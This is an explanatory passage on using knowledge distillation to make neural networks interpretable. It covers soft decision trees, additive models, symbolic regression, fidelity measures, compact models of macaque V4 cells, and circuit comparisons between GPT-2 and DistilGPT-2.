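L = α · H(y, q₁) + (1 − α) · T² · H(p_T, q_T), with H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here y is the true label, p_T and q_T are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, and q₁ is the student's probabilities at temperature 1. The factor T² compensates for the weaker gradients that high temperatures produce. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when they gave the true labels considerably less weight than the soft targets.

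The two parts of the loss can differ in which wrong class's score they lower more. Suppose the student scores the dog photograph 3 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "truck". The true label lowers the "cat" score more than the "truck" score (the gradients are 0.24 and 0.09), because the student gives "cat" more probability. The soft targets at T = 5 lower the "truck" score more (the gradients are 0.21 for "cat" and 0.39 for "truck"), because the teacher gives "cat" more probability than "truck".

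Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The teacher made 67 errors and a smaller network trained alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The network trained alone had no protection against overfitting, so other methods of reducing overfitting might have produced some of the same gain.

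Another experiment gives better evidence that the soft targets carry information. The researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images, but the student still recognised most of the 3s in the test. After they raised its bias for that class, it got 98.6% of them right. They chose the size of the adjustment using the test images, which inflates the result, but a student that had learned nothing about 3s could not have come close. It had learned about them from the probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

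### From extracted trees to distillation

The idea of copying a network to make it readable predates the term "distillation". *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) traces it to Craven and Shavlik, who in 1996 trained a decision tree to approximate a network with one hidden layer. Their tree learned only from the classes the network predicted, not from its probabilities.

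For the next two decades, the best-known work had a different aim. In 2006, Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil wanted to compress a large collection of models into one small network. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (Biehler, Guermazi and Starck, 2022) describes how Buciluă and colleagues generated artificial data points, had the collection label them, and trained the small network on the result. Because a teacher can label any number of artificial inputs, the student need not depend on the original dataset.

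Hinton and colleagues introduced the temperature and the name "distillation" in 2015. They also showed that at very high temperatures the method amounts to minimising the squared difference between the student's scores and the teacher's, which other researchers were already doing. Both groups wanted smaller models. In 2017, Frosst and Hinton returned to Craven and Shavlik's goal of copying a network into a model that people can read.

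### A soft decision tree

An ordinary decision tree sorts an input by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether pixel 300 is brighter than 0.5. Each test in Frosst and Hinton's tree uses the whole image and gives a probability. Node i has a filter wᵢ, with one weight per pixel, and a bias bᵢ. The probability of taking the right-hand branch is

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x · wᵢ + bᵢ))

where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1 and β controls how decisive the tests are. At the bottom of the tree, each leaf stores a fixed set of class probabilities that is the same for every image.

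A leaf's path probability is the product of the probabilities of the branches leading to it. If the chance of going right is 0.9 at the top node and 0.8 at the next, the leaf reached by going right at both has a path probability of 0.72. The tree takes its answer from the leaf with the highest path probability, so in a tree of depth 8, the explanation of one answer is eight filters and the direction taken at each. Averaging all 256 leaves, weighted by path probability, was slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then involve all 255 filters.

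Training adjusts the filters and the leaves together by gradient descent. For target probabilities t and leaf probabilities Q, the loss is each leaf's cross-entropy weighted by its path probability P:

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) Σₖ tₖ log Qₖ^ℓ

The formula printed in the paper takes the logarithm of a negative number, but the text describes this version. Suppose the target is (0.8, 0.2), one leaf stores (0.9, 0.1) and another stores (0.2, 0.8). Their cross-entropies are 0.54 and 1.33. If the image reaches the better-matching leaf with a probability of 0.75, the loss is 0.74. Raising that probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.62, so gradient descent adjusts the filter to make similar images more likely to reach that leaf.

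Early in training, a node can get stuck sending nearly everything to one side, where σ is flat and the gradient almost disappears. Frosst and Hinton therefore add a penalty that favours an even split:

C = −λ Σᵢ [0.5 log rᵢ + 0.5 log(1 − rᵢ)]

Here rᵢ is the average share of images going right at node i, with each image weighted by its probability of reaching the node. An even split adds 0.69λ to the penalty, and a 99-to-1 split adds 2.31λ. An uneven split can be correct near the bottom of the tree, where a node might have to separate two digits that reach it in unequal numbers. Halving the penalty at each level down improved accuracy.

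On MNIST, a soft tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels. It reached 96.76% when trained on a mixture of the labels and a convolutional network's predictions. The network reached 99.21%, so distillation closed about half of the gap. Distillation closed much less of the gap on a dataset of letters described by numerical attributes, where it raised a tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0% and the teacher network reached 95.9%.

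Every filter in the tree applies directly to the pixels, so it can be drawn as an image at any depth, unlike the deep filters of a convolutional network. Frosst and Hinton display a tree of depth 4 with a filter at each node, a bar of class probabilities at each leaf, and the remaining candidate digits written along the branches. At the rightmost of the lowest nodes, only 3 and 8 remain. A reader can easily see that the filter there responds to the two areas where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8.

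That node is an easy case because it only has to tell two digits apart. A filter at the top must divide ten digits into two groups with a single weighted sum, which is harder to put into words. The displayed tree also has only 15 filters, whereas the one with 96.76% accuracy has 255, and each path through that larger tree contains eight images with 784 weights each. In *Rectified Decision Trees*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) consider soft trees much less interpretable than ordinary ones for a related reason: their paths are probabilities rather than definite decisions.

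In the board game Connect 4, the tree's first filter separates positions with pieces near the edges from those with pieces in the centre. Frosst and Hinton treat this split as a discovery about the game, and they may be right, but the network that the tree was trained to copy does not necessarily divide positions the same way.

### Ordinary decision trees

A standard tree-building algorithm chooses one test at a time, so it can't use gradient descent. To get around this, Liu and colleagues trained the tree to predict the teacher's numerical scores, choosing each test to make the scores within each branch as similar as possible. If the teacher's scores for "3" on four images are 4, 3, −3 and −4, their average squared distance from the mean is 12.5. A test that separates the first two images from the last two reduces this to 0.25 within each branch, while a test that groups 4 with −3 and 3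 with −4 reduces it only to 12.25.

The results on MNIST are well below those of the soft tree:

| Student | Size | Without distillation | With distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, Frosst and Hinton | 255 filters | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Ordinary tree of depth 10, Liu and colleagues | up to 1,023 tests | 84.50% | 86.55% | 99.25% |
| Ordinary tree without a depth limit, Li and colleagues | 5,173 nodes | 87.55% | 88.57% | 99.42% |

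Testing one pixel gives little information about a digit because the digit can shift or lean, and this probably explains most of the difference. Liu and colleagues stopped at depth 10 because they consider anything deeper extremely hard to comprehend. Even depth 10 seems too deep, since a path of that length has ten tests and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites an estimate that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two.

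Trees do better on tables of data, where each column means something. On one dataset of 690 records with 15 features, Li and colleagues distilled a random forest, a large collection of trees, into a single tree with 23 rules and an accuracy of 85.5%, close to the forest's 86.1%. Soft targets made this tree smaller and more accurate than one trained without distillation, which needed 52 rules to reach 80.5%.

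Researchers have recently applied the same idea to networks that choose actions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) runs a trained control network in its environment, records each situation and the action the network chose, and fits a decision tree to the record. It then prunes the tree, using the number of leaves as a proxy for interpretability. Leaves are easy to count, but their number doesn't reflect what the tree tests. A tree with twenty leaves that tests single pixels could be harder to understand than one with fifty leaves that tests speed and distance.

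### Additive models

An additive model gives each input feature a curve of its own and adds up the results:

F(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₙ(xₙ)

For a hospital patient, h₁ might show how much each level of blood oxygen raises or lowers the predicted risk. A reader can see the effect at every oxygen level, whereas a single importance score would show only that oxygen matters.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues fitted such curves to the scores of networks with two hidden layers in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018). On a loan dataset, the typical gap between student and teacher (the root-mean-square error) was 1.71 with smooth curves, compared with 3.85 for partial dependence, a common way to calculate a feature's average effect. Both figures are in the units of the loan score.

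They also ran an experiment with a known answer. They trained one network on the exact measurements of pneumonia patients and another on measurements that experts had grouped into ranges. They then trained a student to copy each network, giving both students the exact measurements. The curves copied from the second network had steps in the expected places, so the student had learned a property of that network from its outputs alone. In another experiment, they watched the curves while a network overfitted. They had expected the curves to become bumpier, but mainly the scores grew in size, which made the network overconfident.

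Additive models go wrong when features interact. Suppose a teacher computes x₁ × x₂, where the features are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. The output averages zero at each value of x₁ and at each value of x₂. The best additive copy therefore has two flat curves, so neither feature appears to matter, even though together they determine the output.

Adding a term for each pair of features fixes this example but makes the model harder to read. With 20 features, a plain additive model has 20 curves. Including every pair adds 190 surfaces, and terms for three features can't be drawn as ordinary plots. Tan and colleagues mostly use single-feature curves for this reason. The approach also suits tables better than images, since an MNIST image would need 784 curves and no single pixel has a meaning worth plotting.

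### Formulas

A student can also be an equation found by symbolic regression. This method searches combinations of operations, such as addition, division and exponentials, for a short formula that fits the data. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the search is impractical with many inputs.

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, make the search manageable by copying a network in parts. If a problem needs two functions with 10⁹ candidates each, searching for them separately means considering 2 × 10⁹ candidates instead of 10¹⁸ pairs. They trained a network to predict how simulated particles accelerate. One part of it computes a "message" for each pair of particles, and another turns the sum of the messages into an acceleration, much as the forces on a particle add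 up in physics.

They then checked whether the messages represented forces. For particles that attract each other with a force of 1/r² in two dimensions, they fitted the main components of the messages with combinations of the true force components. In an ordinary network with 100 message components, the fit explained 0.4% of the variation. When they penalised large messages during training, so that only a few components stayed active, it explained 99%. They could then fit formulas for the force to those components. For electric charges, the same penalty gave only 0.4%, but limiting each message to two components gave 94.7%. The network therefore had to be trained to be readable before it could be copied into a formula, and the training method that worked depended on the force.

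Cranmer and colleagues also derived a new formula for the concentration of dark matter in simulations. Their formulas predicted unfamiliar data better than the network did. This is useful to physicists, but it means that the formulas no longer describe the network on such data.

*SymTorch* (2026) turns the approach into a general tool. It lists formulas with different balances of accuracy and length, and lets the user replace part of a network with one of them and then continue training. The resulting hybrid recovered the original network's performance on some tasks. There is no agreed length at which a formula stops being readable, and the search may fail to find a usable formula at all. In *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026), symbolic regression with a fixed search budget struggled with polynomials above degree two, while neural networks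 scored over 84%.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Most of the figures above are accuracies, which measure how often a student is right. Someone who wants to explain the teacher needs to know its fidelity, which is how often, or how closely, its outputs agree with the teacher's. The usual measure is the share of inputs on which both give the same top class. A finer one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares all the probabilities:

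KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

If the teacher outputs (0.95, 0.05, 0.01) and the student outputs (0.52, 0.29, 0.19), both assign the highest probability to the same class, but the divergence is 0.46 instead of 0.

A student's accuracy only loosely limits its fidelity to the teacher. If the teacher misclassifies 2 of 100 cases and the student misclassifies 4, they may disagree on anywhere from 2 cases, if the student repeats both of the teacher's errors, to 6, if their errors fall on different cases. Frosst and Hinton report no agreement rate for their MNIST tree, but the two models' accuracies mean that it must disagree with its teacher on between 2.45% and 4.03% of the test images. The tree may have learned none of the teacher's errors, and people often want an explanation in order to understand those errors.

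Two models can also agree often without one copying the other. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the example of two unrelated models with accuracies of 75% and 95%, which must agree on at least 70% of cases because both are usually right. To account for this, they trained a second student on a different teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. It often agreed nearly as much as the student trained to copy that teacher, so much of the agreement came from student and teacher both being good at the task.

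### Why students fail to match

Stanton and colleagues began with an easy case. They trained a small network on 200 handwritten digits, then used a much larger set of images to train a second network of the same design to copy it. The two networks agreed on more than 99% of test images. The researchers also trained one network to copy a group of five on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. They tried different ways of altering the training images, and the best gave 86% agreement between the copy and the group.

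Lack of capacity can't be the main reason a student network fails to match its teacher. When both had the same 56-layer architecture, they agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, although the student could have matched the teacher perfectly with the same weights. The shortfall also appeared with a different architecture, with larger images and with text. Training on more inputs reduced it slightly.

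The main problem was that the students did not match their teachers even on the inputs they trained on. In one experiment with heavily altered images, student and teacher agreed on just 60% of the training images. For a smaller network, increasing the training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data raised agreement only from 79% to 83%.

To test whether a better solution existed, they started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, the trained student still matched the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. So a good copy exists, but gradient descent from an ordinary random start reaches a different solution.

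A student that copies its teacher poorly can still classify well. In some of the experiments where teacher and student had the same design, the student was more accurate than its teacher, and raising its fidelity made it less accurate. On small datasets, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds instead that the students that gained most from distillation also agreed most with their teachers, though agreement never reached 100%. Since a gain in accuracy doesn't measure fidelity in either case, it is sounder to score the two separately, as *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* does for its distilled tree.

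These failures involve networks trained to copy other networks. A tree of depth 10 or a set of curves often can't represent the teacher's function, so on photographs it would probably match the teacher less closely than a student network does. On a small table of data, the function may be simple enough for a close match, but the match has to be measured.

### Can an imperfect copy explain anything?

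Rudin objects to explaining a model with a copy when the decisions are serious, such as bail or medical treatment. A copy that matched the original perfectly could replace it, so a copy used only to explain the original must sometimes be wrong about it. If the copy agrees with the original 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and a user who doesn't know which ones can't trust the rest.

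Anyone who can run both models on a case can partly address this part of the objection by discarding the explanation if the models disagree. This check can't detect a copy that gives the same answer for a different reason, which Rudin considers the more important problem.

A copy can reproduce a model's predictions while relying on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS might produce the same pattern without depending on race except through those two factors.

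Invented inputs can help show which features a network uses. Suppose that every loan applicant under 25 in a dataset also has a short credit history. A teacher network that uses only age and a student tree that uses only credit history could then agree on every applicant. But the teacher can also label an imaginary 22-year-old with a long credit history, and training the student on such cases would reveal which feature the teacher uses. This works only if someone thinks to vary the right features, and a network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs may be of little interest. The pneumonia experiment is encouraging because Tan and colleagues changed the teacher in a known way and the change appeared in the student.

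Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start. She argues that when the data are tables with meaningful columns, complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones. According to her, three rules based on age and number of past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She proposes that developers should have to show that no readable model is good enough before using an opaque one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats this proposal and predicts that it would rule out opaque models for nearly all high-stakes decisions.

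A distilled model can also replace the network instead of explaining it. Frosst and Hinton use the tree itself to classify new images, and the network only helps to train it. The filters along an image's path through the tree produce the answer, so the explanation doesn't depend on how closely the tree copies the network. Biehler and colleagues, who work at the French banking group BPCE, take the same approach with small trees because of regulation and old computer systems. They accept Rudin's doubt about using a student to explain its teacher. The student is less accurate than its teacher, and the gap is small on some tabular data but large when an ordinary tree classifies digits. Rudin thinks that image models can be made partly interpretable by design without losing accuracy. The poor results of trees that test one pixel at a time don't refute her, because those trees are only one kind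 of readable model.

When the teacher has to stay in use, a student can still be a helpful summary. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. That description fits Tan and colleagues' curves, which they offer as a complement to explanations of single cases. An engineer can use a summary to find a range of blood oxygen that the network may handle oddly, then test the network itself.

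Another approach avoids approximation. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) presents a prototype that traces a network's activations layer by layer and maps them to the branches of a tree, so the tree comes from the network's computation instead of from training on its outputs. The tree's size is likely to be the obstacle. A layer of 20 ReLU units can have up to about a million combinations of active and inactive units, and a tree with a branch for each would be exact but no easier to read than the weights.

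## A compact student taken apart filter by filter

Distillation can produce a network so small that a person can inspect every filter in it. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) first trained a large network to predict how cells in V4, an intermediate area of the macaque visual cortex, respond to images. They then distilled this teacher, which had 60 million parameters, into students with about 12,000 each. Each student predicts the responses of one cell.

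The work appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. A 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, describes it in more detail. The V4 accuracies, filter counts and response rates given here come only from the preprint, so they predate peer review and may differ from the published values.

### From 60 million parameters to 164 filters

Cells in the retina and in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, are fairly easy to model. A single filter followed by a simple non-linear step predicts their responses well, and the filter is easy to inspect. Such models fail for V4, whose cells respond to curves, textures, colours and more. Researchers have had more success with networks trained to recognise objects. They show an image to a network such as ResNet50, take the activations of a middle layer, and fit a weighted sum of them to the cell's response. But such a network has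 tens of millions of parameters, so it is hardly easier to understand than the cell.

Pruning, which removes weights or whole filters that contribute little, is an older way to make a network small enough to read. *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression* (2017) applied compression to this purpose, and cites a greedy filter-pruning method that Abbasi-Asl and Yu published the same year. In 2018, Abbasi-Asl, Yu and others released DeepTune, a framework for modelling V4 cells, which the 2023 preprint cites as earlier evidence that these cells detect a wide range of features. Cowley and colleagues combined pruning with distillation:

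1. Record the cells. Three monkeys saw each image for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded from V4. The 44 training sessions covered about 78,000 different images, with about 50 cells and 2,000 images in a typical session.
2. Train the teacher. The early and middle layers of ResNet50 turn each image into activations, which pass to 25 small networks. The teacher's prediction is the average of theirs.
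3. Distil. The teacher predicts a cell's response to each of 12 million photographs. A student with five convolutional layers, each with 100 filters, learns to reproduce those predictions.
4. Prune the student's filters, starting at the output and working back to the first layer.
5. Retrain the remaining filters on the teacher's predictions.

A cell's response is one number, not a set of class probabilities, so the student simply minimises the squared error and needs no temperature.

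The pruning rule ranks the filters in a layer by how much their output varies across 5,000 images. It then removes as many of the least variable filters as it can while the rest still explain at least 90% of the variation in the layer's output. If five independent filters have variances of 50, 30, 12, 5 and 3, the rule removes the last two, because the others retain 92% of the total. Removing the third as well would leave only 80%. A filter with a small output could still matter to the answer, but retraining may let the remaining filters compensate for its loss. The order of pruning also matters, since working from the first layer to the last left about 100 more filters.

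The researchers scored the models with a noise-corrected R², because a cell's response to the same image varies each time the image is shown. If noise makes up 20% of the variance in a cell's averaged responses, even a perfect model can explain only the other 80%. The correction adjusts for this, so a perfect model scores 1.

| Model | Median noise-corrected R² (preprint) |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 |
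| Student, after pruning | 0.55 |
| Weighted sum of ResNet50 activations | 0.45 |
| Small network trained directly on the recordings | 0.11 |

Distillation reduced the model from about 150,000 filters in the teacher to 164 in the typical student. The last row shows that it also helped the small network learn. A small network overfits badly when trained on a few thousand recorded responses but learns well from the teacher's 12 million predictions.

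Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's press article *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking* reports that the large models beat their competitors by more than 30%, while the preprint puts the gain at about 50%. Both figures could be right, since a score of 0.60 is 50% higher than 0.40, the rough average of the object-recognition networks tested, and 33% higher than 0.45, the score of the best one. The article also gives the students' size as about 1/1,000 of the teacher's, but the *Nature* abstract's figure of 5,000 times smaller is more reliable.

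### Tests on living cells

In later sessions, Cowley and colleagues showed two of the monkeys the images that the students predicted would activate a cell most. Because the electrodes may pick up different cells on different days, the researchers paired each of 78 recorded cells with whichever student best predicted its responses to the other images.

For the first test, they searched 500,000 photographs for the ones that a student responded to most. The living cells responded to these about 2.4 times as strongly as to random photographs. For the second, they synthesised images by gradient ascent from noise, smoothing as they went, and the cells responded about 2.5 times as strongly. The students had predicted a clear advantage for the synthesised images, so they had overestimated the response to images unlike photographs, which is a familiar weakness of activation maximisation.

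In the third test, the researchers changed each colour value in the photographs by only about 4% of its range on average. They used gradient ascent on the student to make one version that should raise the cell's response and gradient descent to make another that should lower it. The first raised responses by 84% on average and the second lowered them by 33%. This is the most demanding of the three tests because a general response to bright, busy pictures is unlikely to explain why two nearly identical pictures change the cell's response in opposite directions. A cell with that general response might still respond strongly to the best of 500,000 photographs, whatever the student had learned.

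The tests are good evidence that the students have learned what the cells respond to, but they do not test the filters inside the students, since any other model with the same outputs would have led to the same images.

### What the students have in common

Most of a student's filters are in its first three layers. All layers after the first are depthwise-separable, with 5×5 spatial filters. The channel-mixing step at the end of layer 3 typically combines dozens of filtered maps into a handful. Cowley and colleagues call this narrowing "consolidation" and found it at layer 3 in almost all of the 219 students.

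A student has to output a single number, so it must narrow somewhere. Surprisingly, it narrows abruptly, and at the same layer for cells with very different preferences. The researchers report that the order of pruning does not explain this. The students' design might still contribute, because layer 3 is also the last layer that shrinks the feature maps. Testing students with more layers, or with the shrinking done elsewhere, would show whether the narrowing moves.

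Filters from different students are also more alike in the early layers (2 and 3) than in the later ones (4 and 5). To compare two 5×5 grids, the researchers scaled each to length 1, multiplied them position by position, added up the products and ignored the sign. During training, they had repeatedly blurred the grids a little to make them easier to read. Blurring makes any two grids more alike, but they applied it equally in all four layers.

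Similar filters don't guarantee similar activations, so the researchers also compared what the layers output for 10,000 photographs. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between two layers. Let X hold one layer's activations, with a row for each unit and a column for each of n images, and let Y hold the other's. After subtracting each row's average,

K(X, Y) = tr(XᵀX YᵀY) / (n − 1)²

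CKA(X, Y) = K(X, Y) / √(K(X, X) · K(Y, Y))

Here tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. XᵀX is a table of how similar the first layer's activations are for each pair of images, and YᵀY is the same for the second layer. CKA measures how well the two tables match, so it doesn't require matching individual units between the networks. CKA is 1 if one layer is a rotated, reordered or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. For layers of one unit each, it is the squared correlation between the two units.

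CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose each layer has two uncorrelated units. The first is identical in both layers and has variance 10. The second has variance 1 and is unrelated between the layers. K(X, Y) is the sum of the squared covariances between the layers, which is 10² = 100, while K(X, X) and K(Y, Y) are both 10² + 1² = 101. CKA is therefore 100/101, or 0.99, although half the units are unrelated.

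Students for different cells were more similar, as measured by CKA, in layers 1 and 2 than in layers 3 and 4. Similarity was low for their final outputs, which had an average squared correlation of 0.11.

If the early layers do similar things in every student, one set should work for every cell. Cowley and colleagues trained a single network for all 219 cells, with shared filters in the first three layers. Ten filters per shared layer were enough to beat the weighted sum of ResNet50 activations, and accuracy levelled off at about 50 per layer. Accuracy was lower when they froze the shared filters at random values and trained everything else, so the filters' shapes matter. The gap narrowed as they added filters, which Cazenavette and colleagues also found with random filters in classifiers. This sharing resembles that of the canonical filters in depthwise classifiers, but it is looser, with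 50 filters per layer rather than eight shapes for a whole network.

### How one student detects dots

The researchers closely examined the student whose preferred images looked most like dots. On drawn test images, it responded most to three or four small dots on the right. They also found real V4 cells that behaved like dot detectors.

The obvious design for a dot detector is a dot-shaped filter with positive weights in the middle and negative weights around them. This student doesn't work that way. To find out where its preference for small dots came from, the researchers ablated its filters one at a time and measured the response to dots of each size again. They summarised the change with an index of dot size invariance:

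DSI = Σ (r′ − r)² / Σ r²

Here r and r′ are the responses to each size before and after the ablation, each measured from its own average. Suppose the intact student gives 10 for a tiny dot, 70 for a small one and 10 for a large one. The average is 30, so r is −20, 40 and −20. If an ablation makes all three responses 25, every r′ is 0 and the index is 1. If it adds 5 to all three, r′ equals r and the index is 0. (An ablation that doubled the student's preference for small dots would also score 1, so it is worth looking at the responses as well as the index.)

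Ablating one filter in layer 4 gave an index of about 1, and the plotted responses were flat. No single filter in layer 3 had as large an effect, so the researchers ablated that layer's filters cumulatively, each time choosing the one whose removal raised the index least. The student still preferred small dots after about 40 of the 54 filters were removed. Of the 12 filters that lasted longest, six carried out a simple computation, and the other six seemed redundant or weaker.

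Four of those six filters respond to the curved parts of a dot's outline at its upper left, upper right, lower left and lower right. The other two respond to large edges with negative output. The student adds the six maps together and applies ReLU.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the four corner filters outputs 3 at a point just inside its corner. In a small dot, the four points coincide, so the outputs add up to 12. The outline has no large edges, so the two edge filters subtract only 2, leaving 10. In a large dot, the four points are far apart, so each gets only 3. The edge filters now subtract 4, and ReLU turns the resulting −1 at each point into 0. A tiny dot gives the corner filters too little to respond to.

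The ReLU is essential to this. Without it, the four corners would total 12 across the map wherever they fell, and their overlap would make no difference. The inhibition is only part of the mechanism. Even if the edge filters subtracted 2 at each point in both cases, the small dot would leave 10 and the large dot 4 × 1 = 4.

The same layer-4 filter largely explains the preference for several dots. Its largest weights lie around its rim, so it responds best to dots with some space between them.

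This is about as complete as an explanation of a network's preference gets. It names the filters, gives the arithmetic and shows by ablation that most other filters in the layer are not needed. But the researchers chose a student with an unusually simple preference, and dot size is only part of its behaviour. They suggest that many of the remaining filters deal with other things, such as background texture. A student that responds to complicated textures might be impossible to describe this briefly, even if it had just as few filters.

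### One function, more than one mechanism

These ablations show how the student detects dots. The teacher may do it differently and still give the same outputs. The larger of two numbers a and b, for example, equals both

a + ReLU(b − a) and (a + b + |a − b|) / 2

For 3 and 5, both formulas give 5, the first as 3 + 2 and the second as (8 + 2)/2. They agree for every other pair too, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. But if an ablation sets the difference between a and b to zero, the first gives 3 and the second gives 4.

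The student shows one way a few dozen filters can produce these responses. The teacher's computation must differ at least in part, since it begins with ResNet50's filters and averages 25 networks. But the student limits how complicated the explanation has to be, because it shows that 60 million parameters aren't needed to predict these cells about as well as the teacher does.

Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee fidelity here either. If the teacher explains 60% of a cell's variance and the student 55%, the correlation between the two sets of predictions could in principle be as low as

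√(0.60 × 0.55) − √(0.40 × 0.45) = 0.57 − 0.42 = 0.15

The real correlation is surely much higher, since the student was trained to match the teacher. The preprint also reports a correlation of 0.96 between the two models' accuracies across cells, but this means only that both models predict the same cells well or poorly.

Cowley and colleagues want to explain the cells, so the student needs to work like the brain, and it hardly matters whether it also works like its teacher. They propose that V4 cells draw on a common pool of cells in V1 and V2 and differ in how they combine those inputs. The students' early layers are similar, but this is weaker evidence for the proposal than it looks. Every student for cells from the same session copies a different weighted sum of the same teacher's outputs, so the students could resemble each other because they share a teacher. The cortex also has feedback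 connections and other mechanisms that the students lack. The researchers suggest testing the proposal by tracing the connections between real cells and by interfering with them, which would not depend on either network.

### Comparing circuits in teachers and students

When researchers want to explain the teacher, they can inspect both networks and check whether the student kept the teacher's mechanism. Two studies did this with GPT-2, a 12-layer language model from 2019, and DistilGPT-2, its six-layer student. Each layer of these models has 12 attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, a small fully connected network that processes each word's activations separately.

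Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, gave both models sentences containing a run of numbers, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, and measured how far the score for the next number exceeded the score for the last one given. They then ablated one component at a time by replacing its activations with averages from scrambled sentences. Both models use heads with the same three jobs, but the student depends on each of them far more:

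| Job of the head | Loss of the lead when ablated, teacher | Loss of the lead when ablated, student |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moving them to the end of the sentence | 42% | 73% |
| Finding the successor | 35% | 78% |

The student had also dropped a head that detects repeated items, and one of its MLPs seemed to perform the functions of two MLPs in the teacher. An engineer who ablated the student to measure how much the teacher relies on its successor head would therefore overestimate that reliance by a factor of two.

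The surviving heads may be weaker evidence about distillation than they seem. The teacher's three heads, which are head 4 of layer 4, head 11 of layer 7 and head 1 of layer 9, correspond to head 4 of layer 2, head 11 of layer 3 and head 1 of layer 4 in the student. The head numbers all match, which would be very unlikely if the student had developed these heads from scratch. DistilGPT-2's developers initialised it with a copy of every other teacher layer, so it probably inherited the heads and then adapted them. A student that starts from random weights, as the V4 students did, has no teacher weights to inherit.

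Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the same two models on tasks for which other researchers had already identified the circuits in GPT-2. In one task, the model reads that a war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17__ and must fill the blank with a number above 32. The student was right 87.3% of the time and the teacher 94.0%. A comparison head in the teacher's layer 9 closely matches a head in the student's layer 4, with an average correlation of 0.945 between their attention patterns. Both are head 1 in their layers, and Haskins and Adams identified the same pair as successor heads, so inheritance may explain this match too.

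In the other task, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives something to someone, and the model has to continue with "Mary". GPT-2 ranked the right name higher 94.8% of the time, but DistilGPT-2 did so only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, without testing it, that the student favours whichever name appears more often. None of DistilGPT-2's heads replaced the teacher's heads that pick out the right name.

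Despite this failure, the average CKA between corresponding layers was 0.921. As the worked example above shows, a circuit that accounts for little of a layer's variance hardly affects CKA. The researchers also calculated CKA on short children's stories, in which this skill may seldom matter. A high value therefore means that two networks represent ordinary text similarly, but they may not share a given circuit.

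Haskins and Adams proposed a score that is meant to be more sensitive to circuits. It matches each component of the teacher to the most similar one in the student and averages

S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

over all the matches. S is the similarity of the two components' activations. I_T and I_S are their influences, meaning the effect of ablating each one as a share of the largest such effect in its own model. On the task with the names, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.918, which seems to contradict the collapse that Faumi and Sumanathilaka found. But the two studies agree about behaviour. From the average and the gap that Haskins and Adams report, the right name's lead works out at about 3.2 in the teacher and −0.5 in the student, so the student preferred the wrong name in their test as well.

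The score stays high because most components have little to do with the task. GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. If 146 of these have no influence in either model and a similarity of 0.95, the score reaches 0.89 even if the ten that matter contribute nothing. An average weighted by influence would be a better test of whether the circuit survived.

Studies of other models also disagree about how much a student takes from its teacher. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) compares the features used by a teacher, its student and an independently trained network, and concludes that students closely mimic how the teacher learns features. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compares students with control networks and finds the transfer inconsistent. It describes distillation as a regulariser (something that limits overfitting) whose effect depends on the data.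 Both findings can be true, since two networks can use the same features and still combine them into different answers.

*Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains students to match the activity of chosen circuits inside the teacher as well as its outputs. These students acquired internal mechanisms aligned with the teacher's and outperformed students trained on outputs alone. This makes them better guides to the teacher, but someone has to find the teacher's circuits before training can begin, and that already involves much of the work of explaining the teacher.

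## Displaying and copying the inside of language models

The comparisons of GPT-2 with its student treated each attention head and MLP as a single part. To study smaller parts of a language model, researchers have had to adapt the display and copying methods they developed for images, and some of these work less well on text.

### Passages coloured by activation

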